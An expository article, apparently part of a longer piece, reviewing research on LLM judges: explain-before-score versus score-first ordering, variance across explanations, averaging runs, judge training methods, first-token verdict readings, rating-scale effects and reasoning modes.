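In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) had Falcon-7b-instruct, a small open model, rate conversations between customers and an Amazon assistant from 1 to 5. The model did better on 12 of 14 measures when it wrote its analysis before the rating instead of after it. The Spearman correlation between its ratings and human ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.23.

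Many of the 14 measures overlap, and several reflect the same change. The researchers counted a score of 3 or lower as a defective conversation. When the model gave the rating first, it called nearly every conversation defective and recognized only 1% of the satisfactory ones, compared with 39% when it wrote the analysis first. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 67%; calling every conversation defective would also have achieved 59%. Writing the analysis first made the model less harsh and somewhat better at telling good conversations from bad.

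That prompt also listed four things to analyze, including the user's goal and the user's feedback, while the rating-first prompt asked only for a brief explanation. Such a list could help whether the rating comes first or last. Jia and colleagues credit the improvement to better agreement between the scores and the reasons, which sometimes conflicted when the rating came first. This agreement is useful to a reader, but a score can match its explanation and still be wrong.

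*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of political statements from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores above 50 as "true" and compared the results with the verdicts of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. They expected asking for the explanation before the score to work better, because a model that has already given a score will probably write an explanation to match it.

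With gpt-4-0613, accuracy was 62.9% when the score came first and 64.9% when the explanation came first. The difference is only about 25 of the 1,267 statements, so chance could account for much of it. The explain-first prompt also asked for "a thorough analysis", and its replies totaled 314,000 tokens, compared with 118,000 for the score-first prompt. Any effect of the explanation text therefore comes from a long analysis, and a shorter one might have done less.

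An earlier version of GPT-4 had reached 64.9% accuracy with only a score and 68.4% with an explanation first. GPT-4 was calling too many statements true, so Pelrine and colleagues raised the cutoff from 50 to 71, a value they had chosen on separate statements. Accuracy with only a score rose to 68.2%, nearly the same gain as from explaining. Much of the benefit of explaining could therefore have come from lower scores overall, which have a similar effect to a higher cutoff. Accuracy alone doesn't measure whether the explanation also improved the ranking of the statements.

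### Newer tests often favor the score first

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest the opposite. The most direct is in *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Three Qwen models rated how well users had received a chatbot's answers in 700 real conversations, and experts rated the same conversations from 1 to 5.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Unlike a correlation, it falls when a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low.

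| Model | Score only | Score first | Reasons first | Instruction effect | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.565 | 0.564 | 0.245 | −0.001 | −0.319 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.620 | 0.587 | 0.577 | −0.033 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.690 | +0.036 | −0.043 |

Giving the reasons first produced the lowest agreement for all three models. This is an unusually clean test of order because the two prompts that request an explanation differ only in the output format and the examples of it. For the two Qwen3 models, however, the effects are not much larger than the variation between parts of the data. The explanation was also only one sentence long, which leaves little room for analysis.

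Agreement for Qwen2.5-14B dropped sharply, partly because the level or spread of its scores changed. Its Pearson correlation, which ignores both, fell much less, from 0.577 to 0.476. The explanation did make the model's ranking of the conversations worse, but rescaling the scores might recover some of the lost agreement.

Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-Max did best when the score came first, and they interpret this as evidence that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning steps. The order contradicts this interpretation, at least for the reasoning in the reply. The model wrote its explanation after giving the score, so any gain over a bare score has to be an effect of the instruction.

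Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, also report that their judge agreed better with people when the score came first, though they give no figures. The judge, the 32-billion-parameter open model OLMo2, rated text from 0 to 2. Putting the score first let them cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. With this order, software can stop the reply after the number and keep any effect of the instruction to explain, for little more computation than direct scoring.

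*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that the score-first order also worked better in a model trained to grade essays. It also produced explanations that received higher G-Eval ratings. But the training may have favored this outcome, because a larger model wrote the training explanations with the correct scores in view. The smaller model therefore learned from explanations that justified a known score, which are poor examples of how to work out a score.

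### What an explanation can leave out

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) ran the largest of the newer tests in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether shoppers would do things such as redeem a coupon, then checked the predictions against records of what the shoppers had done. In most comparisons, they measured the model's probability of "yes" either immediately or after it had written two to four sentences of reasoning.

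AUC measures ranking as the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen shopper who acted than to one who did not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The immediate answer ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In one test that changed only the position of the decision, AUC was 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the reasoning first.

The size of the gap depended heavily on training. It reached 14.5 points in models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on shopping data. In Qwen3.5-27B, the model they started from, it ranged from a 3.9-point advantage for answering immediately to a 2.2-point disadvantage. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI reasoning model, putting the number before the prose gave 0.824 instead of 0.810. GPT-5.5 does hidden reasoning in both cases, so this small difference reflects only the order of the visible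 text.

The study also suggests that explaining first can do harm by changing the information the predictions rely on. The format wasn't the cause, since inserting an empty reasoning block left the ranking almost unchanged. The best predictor of whether a shopper would redeem a grocery coupon was how often that shopper had redeemed coupons before. In a model trained to write reasons first, the correlation between its predictions and this history was 0.716 when it answered immediately, but only 0.305 when it explained first. Only 17% of the explanations mentioned the history. Many instead gave plausible reasons about price, regardless of the shopper.

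Something similar could happen when a model rates an essay or a moral case. Writing about one consideration may give it more influence over the score, at the expense of facts the explanation omits. Those facts are still in the prompt, but these results suggest that the model often uses them less.

Explaining first also changed the average level of the predictions. When another of the fine-tuned models answered immediately, it gave shoppers an average probability of 76% of redeeming a grocery coupon, although only 20% did. When it explained first, its average fell to 21%, but it ranked shoppers slightly less accurately, with its AUC falling from 0.697 to 0.682.

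### Moral reasons before and after a decision

The order of explanation and answer can also change the reasons a model gives. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. The models either reasoned step by step before deciding or decided first and explained afterwards.

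Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted their reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they were based on an act's outcome, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning they were based on duties or principles, such as protecting the vulnerable or treating all lives as equal. The sorting had an F1 score of 0.82 on a sample that the researchers labeled by hand.

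In explanations written after the decision, roughly 62% of reasons were consequentialist and 38% deontological. Reasoning written before the decision was more deontological, averaging about 53% consequentialist and 47% deontological across all the dilemmas. Samway and colleagues describe this earlier reasoning as favoring deontological principles overall. It did favor them in dilemmas centered on gender or social status, but the average was close to even. The difference between the two orders is clearer than any general leaning in the earlier reasoning.

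The models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, even though they appealed less to outcomes. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the average was 0.641 when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first.

The study classifies egalitarianism, the view that all lives have equal value, as deontological. But models that cited it more often in their reasoning also tended to save the larger group more often. If every life counts equally, five lives can outweigh one, so sorting reasons by moral theory doesn't show which choice they support.

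Across models, the kinds of reasons given before a decision tracked the choices more closely than the kinds given afterwards. This could be because the reasoning shaped the decision or because a general tendency in each model produced both, and Samway and colleagues say they cannot establish causality. The study's ordinary models always gave reasons for their choices, so the results can't separate the effect of the instruction to give reasons from the effect of the reasons themselves. A choice between two groups is also coarser than a graded judgement, where an argument could shift the score without reversing the verdict.

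The result still matters for anyone who wants a model's reasons along with its moral ratings. Asking for the score first prevents the explanation's wording from affecting it, but the model may then give different kinds of reasons than it would have given before scoring.

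## How one explanation narrows the range of scores

In the invented case of Dana, who kept the $200 and mailed back the wallet, the model gave a 5 or a 6 after an explanation about the theft, and a 3 or a 4 after one about the returned wallet. Once the model has written about the theft, the probability of a 3 or a 4 is zero, although those scores made up 30% of the overall distribution. A researcher who reads the score distribution after one explanation therefore sees only part of the uncertainty in the rating.

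### Variation within and between explanations

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, splits the variance of a score S into two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S|E)] + Var(E[S|E])

E on its own is the explanation, and E followed by square brackets means "the average of". The term E[Var(S|E)] is the variance within explanations, which is how much the score still varies once the model has written a particular explanation, averaged over all the explanations it could write. The term Var(E[S|E]) is the variance between explanations, which is how much the average score changes from one explanation to another.

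In Dana's case, the theft explanation has a probability of 0.7, an average score of 5.2 and a variance of 0.16. The wallet explanation has a probability of 0.3, an average score of 3.5 and a variance of 0.25. The overall average score is 4.69.

- Variance within explanations: 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.187
- Variance between explanations: 0.7 × (5.2 − 4.69)² + 0.3 × (3.5 − 4.69)² = 0.607
- Total: 0.794

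About three quarters of the variance comes from which explanation the model happens to write. Someone who read the probabilities after only the theft explanation would find a variance of 0.16, a fifth of the total, and would think the rating much more certain than it is. With a real judge, the choice of explanation could account for a smaller share, since different explanations may all lead to the same score. The law also applies to other sources of variation, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses it to separate ordinary noise in the scores from differences due to the researcher's choice of judges.

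*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same problem in judges that had the option of answering "conflicting" when the evidence was mixed. They reasoned before they answered, and that reasoning had already committed them to a verdict, so a tiny probability on "conflicting" afterwards is not evidence that they never considered it.

Repeating the whole rating captures both kinds of variation but doesn't separate them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges rate answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between repeated ratings of the same answer made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. These repeated ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between closely matched answers was 0.19 to 0.36 points. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) took ten ratings of each answer, and at least one in five differed from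 that answer's most frequent rating.

### Four judges with and without explanations

The lost variation can matter when a judge compares two similar answers. Suppose the judge rates them from 1 to 9. For answer A, 60% of the explanations it might write lead to a 7 and 40% lead to an 8. For answer B, 60% lead to a 7 and 40% lead to a 6. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the mean is 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B.

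Suppose the judge writes one explanation for each answer, and both are of the more common kind. It then puts all its probability on 7 both times, so the two means are equal as well. A judge that scored directly might have split its probability between 7 and 8 for A and between 6 and 7 for B, which would have given A the higher mean.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing in the same experiments in which the mean usually beat the mode. Their four judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. Prometheus-2-7B's developers had trained it specifically for judging. When a prompt asked for an explanation, the judge wrote a brief one before giving its judgment.

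The study used two standard collections of paired answers: RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, and MT-Bench, limited to the 1,132 pairs on which the human raters all agreed. A judge earned one point for favoring the answer people preferred and half a point for a tie.

The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the score distribution. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 with direct scoring and 0.039 after an explanation, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original scale from 1 to 9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The distribution was narrower after an explanation in all 12 comparisons they report for these two models.

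This table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when the judges rated each answer separately.

| Judge | Mode, explained first | Mode, direct | Mean, explained first | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the mode. This difference is the best evidence that narrowing the range of scores caused much of the loss in accuracy. If the explanations had just made the judgments worse, accuracy should have fallen about as much with the mode as with the mean.

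The researchers also had the judges score both answers in a single prompt. Across separate and joint scoring, judges did better without explanations in 30 of 40 cases when the researchers used the mean. These cases are not independent, because they share the same four judges. Explanations had only a slight effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. On MT-Bench, its separate ratings were 83.6% accurate with explanations and 83.2% without.

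In a related test, GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers. On one set of lists, it agreed with the reference preferences 86.1% of the time when it ranked the answers immediately, and 82.2% when it first compared every pair in writing. Those reference preferences came from GPT-4o itself, but immediate ranking also did better on two other sets, including MT-Bench, where the preferences came from people.

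In every explain-then-score test in the study, the judge wrote only one explanation, choosing the most probable token at each step. The measured spread therefore leaves out the variance between explanations, and the results don't show how these judges would have done with scores averaged over several explanations.

### When a judge needs the explanation

The results changed when the judges named the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. When its choice was computed from the probabilities of the two verdicts, Prometheus-2-7B was right on MT-Bench 75.4% of the time with explanations and 33.4% without them. Guessing would get 50%, so without explanations it tended to favor the worse answer. Taking only its most probable verdict gave a smaller drop, from 51.5% with explanations to 43.0% without them. Its developers had trained it to write reasoning before a judgment, so giving an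 immediate verdict may have been too unfamiliar.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also did worse at naming the better of two answers without explanations, by 3.5 to 8 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a small model than rating one, so the reasoning helps more than the narrowing hurts. Explanations were mostly unnecessary when the model scored both answers in one prompt. Prometheus-2-7B reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way without an explanation, which was better than it had done at naming the winner with one.

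*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found a benefit from explanations, in this case greater consistency. Its judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before their verdict, and they became less consistent on both the easy and the hard sets of questions when asked for the verdict alone. This doesn't contradict the accuracy results, since a judge can be consistently wrong. But explanations evidently don't make judges steadier in every respect, because Wang, Zhang and Choi found that they made severe position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, more common.

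A model with a narrow score distribution may still be able to describe disagreement among people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, told models to consider possible disagreement and estimate what share of people would, for example, call a post hate speech. On the items that divided people most, ordinary chat models came closer to the human split with a chain of thought than without one in 70% of comparisons. Models trained to reason did better than ordinary ones on these items in only 18% of comparisons.

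Asking for the share directly also worked much better than sampling ten labels and counting them, winning 98.3% of comparisons on the divided items. Someone who wants to know how much people would disagree about Dana should therefore ask the model directly rather than infer it from the spread of the model's own scores.

### Averaging over several explanations

A researcher can run the whole procedure several times to recover the variation that one explanation hides. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for problems with a correct answer. They had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question, then discarded the reasoning and kept the most common answer. PaLM 540B's accuracy on the standard set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

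The method relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer, and on mistakes producing many different ones. Ratings have no single correct answer. They also have an order, which a majority vote ignores.

Suppose ten explanations of Dana's act lead to four scores of 3, three of 5 and three of 6. The vote returns 3, although six of the ten scores are at least 5. The mean is 4.5, which is a meaningful position between 3 and 6 on a scale of wrongness. For arithmetic problems, the mean would be a worse choice than the vote, since averaging answers of 18 and 26 gives 22, which neither chain of thought supports. Even for ratings, the mean doesn't show that the explanations split into two groups, which is visible only if all ten scores are kept.

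The mean also suits the usual measures of agreement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, prove that predicting the expected correct score, given the item and the explanation, both minimizes squared error and maximizes Pearson's correlation. A model's own mean is only an estimate of this expected score, and a poor one if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

Averaging across runs can use either one sampled score from each run or the mean of the score distribution after each explanation. In the Dana example, one sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.89. Using the mean after one explanation removes the variance within explanations but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.78. Averaging the means from eight independent explanations lowers it to 0.28. Most of the improvement therefore requires sampling more explanations, and no calculation on the probabilities after a single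 explanation can achieve it.

One remedy is to average several runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, from a company that sells AI evaluation, tested this on 1,753 questions with four answers each. The judge explained before scoring, and accuracy was the share of questions on which it gave the best answer the highest score. Averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Three runs gave about 70% of that gain. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, gained 19.1 points.

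Ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, and the study counted every tie as an error. Settling ties by coin flip could have raised single-run accuracy to as much as about 82%. Much of the gain may therefore come from finer scores, which are useful for choosing among answers but less impressive than a ten-point improvement in judgment would be.

Averaging also raised accuracy at a temperature of zero, from 72.5% to 77.1%, because the outputs still varied between runs that should have been identical. The study kept the models' separate reasoning mode off, so the gain could be smaller with it on.

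Averaging more runs doesn't correct an error that all the explanations share. If every explanation of Dana's act leaves out the returned wallet, the average of a thousand scores will be stable but still give that fact too little weight.

### Training a judge on its own explanations

Training can also make the score after each explanation more accurate. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, start from a flaw in the usual training method, which rewards a model for putting high probability on the correct score but doesn't account for how far off the other scores are.

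Suppose the correct score is 1. One judge gives it a probability of 0.6 and puts the remaining 0.4 on a score of 2. Another also gives it 0.6, but puts the remaining 0.4 on 5. Standard training penalizes both equally. TRACT adds a penalty based on the mean:

(Σ s × P(s | x, e) − s*)²

Here s* is the correct score. The first judge's mean is 1.4, so its penalty is 0.16. The second judge's mean is 2.6, so its penalty is 2.56. The full training objective also keeps the standard penalty on the words of the explanation and the score, so that the model still learns to write both.

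Training has two stages:

1. The researchers train a small model on roughly 100,000 examples with explanations and scores written by GPT-4. This temporary model then writes its own explanation for each example.
2. They discard the temporary model's scores, pair its explanations with the original GPT-4 scores, and use these pairs to train a fresh copy of the small model.

The second stage is needed because a judge in use has to score from its own explanations rather than GPT-4's. After the first stage, the typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points when the model used GPT-4's explanations and 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 points with both the explanations used in training and new ones the model wrote.

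With Mistral-7B as the starting model, TRACT's scores had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores on four test sets. Standard training with explanations gave 0.557, and training with the distance penalty but no explanations gave 0.623, so most of the improvement didn't depend on explanations. But both parts of the method mattered, since using the distance penalty with GPT-4's explanations gave only 0.556.

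How the researchers read the score also made a large difference. One judge, trained by the standard method on self-written explanations, reached 0.521 when they took the score it wrote and 0.617 when they took the mean of its score distribution. Writing one explanation had narrowed that distribution, but the remaining probabilities were evidently still useful.

Averaging over as many as five explanations improved the conventionally trained judges but barely changed TRACT's results. In terms of the variance formula, this may be because TRACT's training pushes the mean after every explanation toward the same correct score, which should reduce the variance between explanations. The training may also make the explanations less useful to anyone who wants to learn from them. Some of the self-written explanations must have argued for the wrong score, and pairing them with the correct score could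 teach the judge to rely less on its own reasons.

*REAL*, by Zhang and colleagues, extends the approach with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and is rewarded for good ones. The judge writes new explanations throughout training and gets a higher reward the closer its mean is to the correct score. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average correlation was 0.084 higher than with conventional training on examples and 0.183 higher than with the untrained model.

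### Reading a verdict from the first token

Direct scoring avoids the narrowing but has a measurement problem, because software often reads the probabilities at the first token of the reply even when the model wouldn't have started with a score. Suppose the scores from 1 to 5 have a combined probability of 2%, and the other 98% is on words such as "The" and "Both". Rescaling that 2% to 100% produces what looks like a complete score distribution.

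Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* with five small open models. The prompt asked each model to choose the better of two answers and reply with exactly one character. On the harder of two test sets, the three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

The researchers took the more probable of the two verdict tokens as the first-token verdict anyway, and compared it with the verdict the model reached when allowed to write. On 924 pairs where a model wouldn't have begun with a verdict, swapping the order of the answers changed the first-token verdict 89.7% of the time and the written verdict 47.5% of the time. In 827 of the 829 cases where the first-token verdict changed, it had picked whichever answer came first.

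Even a model that starts with a verdict may contradict it later in the reply. Qwen3-4B began with one letter and then argued for the other answer in 5.5% of the checked replies that had a readable conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B did this in none of the 300 replies checked.

The choice of reading method changed accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten test conditions, partly because the models were close to guessing on the pairs where the readings differed. A first-token reading is therefore more likely to mislead someone studying a judge's biases than someone who only wants its verdicts. Villuri and colleagues studied choices between two answers, so the size of the effect on a rating scale is unknown. Their main precaution, reporting how often the model's most probable first token is an allowed answer, also works for ratings.

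### The numbers on the scale

The range of allowed scores also affects the result. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated the same answers by the same criteria on 13 scales, and the researchers converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 scale. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of this may be ordinary variation between repeated ratings. But scores changed more on tasks that called for more judgment, such as rating a piece of writing, than on tasks with checkable answers.

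Some of the scales were deliberately unusual, and they revealed a bias toward round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of its ratings, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of its ratings, which converts to 100. Both scores may represent a rating of "excellent", but on the unusual scale the model gave the whole number nearest the maximum.

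Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer made its scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale agree more often with those on the 0 to 5 scale. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

Familiar scales caused smaller shifts. The average rating on Arena-Hard was 97.4 on a 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 scales. Someone who compares explain-then-score on one of these scales with direct scoring on another could therefore mistake a four-point effect of the scale for an effect of the explanation.

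A finer scale doesn't necessarily give finer ratings either. When Wang, Zhang and Choi switched from a 1–9 scale to a 1–99 scale, ties in GPT-4o's direct scoring rose slightly, from 17% to 20%, with the mode as the score. Ties fell from 16% to 3% when they used the mean rounded to the nearest whole score. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues found that the best range depended on both the judge and the set of items.

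## When reasoning changes ratings and when it improves them

A reasoning model combines the explanation and rating steps in a single call. It writes a long chain of thought, which providers usually call thinking, before its visible reply. Asked to rate how wrong Dana's act was from 1 to 7, the model may write several hundred tokens about the stolen $200 and the returned wallet before replying "5".

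The score depends on the thinking just as it depends on a pasted explanation, so the earlier sum over possible explanations applies here too. But users often can't read the thinking, because some providers show only a summary.

### What turning thinking on and off compares

Many reasoning models have a setting that turns thinking off, so the model starts its visible reply immediately. The weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. Comparing one model with thinking on and off is therefore fairer than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, since two models usually differ in training and often in size.

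Comparing scores with thinking on and off still can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text, because turning thinking on changes both the mode the model works in and the text before the score. Many prompts also ask for an explanation in the visible reply in both modes. The researcher is then comparing a short explanation with a short explanation plus long thinking, and neither is direct scoring.

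Providers' thinking settings also differ. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two modes in five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 1,024 tokens for thinking but averaged only 33, which is a sentence or two. Qwen3.5-397B, which had an on-off switch, averaged 2,639. Gemini 3 Flash had no "off" setting, so Madur compared its "minimal" and "low" settings.

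Even a true "off" setting may not stop a model from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Lei, Lin and colleagues turned thinking off, or as low as it would go, in six models and looked at what they wrote before their answers. In one example, the task is to find the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is 5√5. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B worked through the Pythagorean theorem in its visible reply before giving the answer, 50.

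Another model, GPT-5.5, labeled each reply by whether it contained an explicit inference step. On a sample, its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time. The table shows how often such a step appeared.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus an instruction to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
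| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems, which could explain part of the difference, but the format also matters. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same multiple-choice questions in other formats for Qwen3-32B, visible inference fell from 87% to 37% in the yes-or-no version and rose to 90% in the open-ended version.

On open-ended questions, suppressing the reasoning with the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points. For four of the models, the researchers also began the reply with "The answer is", which cut average accuracy on those questions from 84% to 33%.

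Lei and colleagues did not test rating scales. Asking for a number from 1 to 7 resembles multiple choice, because the model picks from a short list, so some reasoning may well appear in replies meant to contain none. If it does, a comparison of the two modes will understate the effect of reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters often skipped its thinking when the setting was on. The safest check is to save the full output in both modes and count the tokens.

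### Judges that check, and judges that overthink

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the thinking setting on and off to find out which kinds of judging benefit from it. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose the better of two answers on three standard test sets. The prompts for the two modes were almost identical. Both asked for a comparison and an explanation before the verdict, but the prompt used with thinking off asked for a short explanation.

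Thinking helped most on mathematics and coding, where the gains also took the fewest extra tokens. It helped little, and sometimes hurt, on knowledge questions and on safety questions, such as whether a model should have refused a request. The researchers describe three patterns in the individual cases they examined.

Thinking helps when the judge has to check something. One problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 in that range, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. The judge preferred the answer with the wrong count of 7s in 49 when thinking was off, because that answer's explanation was more detailed. With thinking on, it did the calculation and chose the other answer.

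A judge does not need to reason first when the better answer is obvious. When one answer attributed the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning.

Thinking can also do harm, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant considerations. Their example is a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. With thinking on, the judge discussed the patient's dominant arm and the merits of 128 and 256 hertz forks, then chose the wrong answer. A simpler explanation is that the judge believed the wrong option was medically correct, and more thinking couldn't supply a fact it didn't know. With thinking off, it picked the right answer partly because that answer was more detailed, the same preference that misled it on the factors of 7.

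These are selected cases, so they don't show how common each pattern is, but a further experiment suggests that the harmful one is at least not rare. The researchers trained a small program, called a router, to decide which pairs of answers needed a reasoning judge. It chose between Llama-3.1-8B and a version of that model with extra training in reasoning. Used alone, the ordinary model was right 67.3% of the time and the reasoning model 79.9%, at about four times the cost. With the router, accuracy was 80.9% at about three times the cost, slightly better than using the reasoning model every time.

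Zhang and colleagues had the judge itself, Qwen3-4B, decide whether each pair required reasoning. It labeled nearly all of them as requiring it, so it was useless as a router.

All these judges chose between two answers, which can hide a large change in ratings because both answers can lose two points and keep their order. Liu, Yu and colleagues instead had Qwen3 models score single answers for quality from 0 to 9. Thinking brought the scores closer to the reference scores for every model size except the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which often did no thinking. But the reference scores came from another reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to think at length, and two reasoning models might agree more with each other without either being closer to people's ratings. When the researchers trained the judges on the reference model's scores, most of the difference between thinking and not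 thinking disappeared.

### Ratings of translations and summaries

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models' ratings with human ratings. The models rated summaries from SummEval for four qualities, using G-Eval's prompts. For translations, the prompt told the model to list the errors and how serious each one was, and the score was derived from that list.

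They paired each reasoning model with a similar ordinary one. The table shows each pair's correlations with human ratings, with the ordinary model first. The figures for summaries are Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of items two raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. The figures for English-to-German translations are Pearson correlations.

| Models | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Relevance | Fluency | Translation |
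|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 0.462, 0.381 | 0.331, 0.565 | 0.446, 0.303 | 0.356, 0.157 | 0.490, 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1 Qwen 32B | 0.372, 0.293 | 0.449, 0.540 | 0.404, 0.304 | 0.348, 0.281 | 0.521, 0.388 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1 Llama 70B | 0.487, 0.380 | 0.293, 0.228 | 0.437, 0.322 | 0.284, 0.330 | 0.590, 0.421 |
| GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini (high effort) | 0.321, 0.482 | 0.430, 0.242 | 0.370, 0.311 | 0.263, 0.311 | 0.410, 0.577 |

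The first two rows fit the idea that reasoning helps with checking. DeepSeek R1 was much better than V3 at judging whether a summary agreed with the facts in the article, but worse at judging the other three qualities. The last two rows don't fit this idea, because OpenAI's o3-mini was better than GPT-4o-mini at judging coherence and fluency but much worse at judging factual consistency.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of reasoning. R1 was developed from the same base model as V3 but had much more training, mostly on problems with known answers. That training could have made it worse at recognizing good prose, whether or not it reasons about a particular summary. OpenAI has not published the sizes of o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, so Larionov and colleagues could only assume that they were comparable.

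The better evidence comes from comparing o3-mini with itself at three levels of reasoning effort. Its correlation with human ratings of English-to-German translations was 0.471 at low effort, 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. For Chinese to English, it was 0.491, 0.505 and 0.568. The correlation barely changed for Hebrew to English or for summaries, where the average was 0.335, 0.333 and 0.337. More reasoning improved some of the translation ratings, which are built on a list of errors, but had almost no effect on the summary ratings, which are general impressions.

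The model o3-mini also wrote more when it gave a translation a lower score. At high effort, the correlation between the length of its reasoning and the score was −0.474. A bad translation has more errors to list, so its quality could explain both the length and the score. The correlation therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers scores.

### Grading mathematics

Even in mathematics, which seems ideal for a judge that reasons, reasoning may help less with grading a solution than with picking the better of two answers. A grader has to decide how much credit an incomplete proof deserves, and that depends partly on conventions chosen by whoever wrote the mark scheme.

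*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested five models on two sets of competition mathematics with human grades. When the models reasoned freely, their grades often became less consistent and agreed with the human grades about as well as without reasoning. When the prompt specified a structure for the reasoning, agreement recovered and was often better than without reasoning. The benefit was largest for models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. In Chen and Wan's physics study, by contrast, the strictest template no longer helped GPT-4o.

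The most reliable method, simpler than either, was a single prompt instructing the model to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them. It may work because the model only has to compare the two, without solving the problem itself, which is the hard part of competition mathematics.

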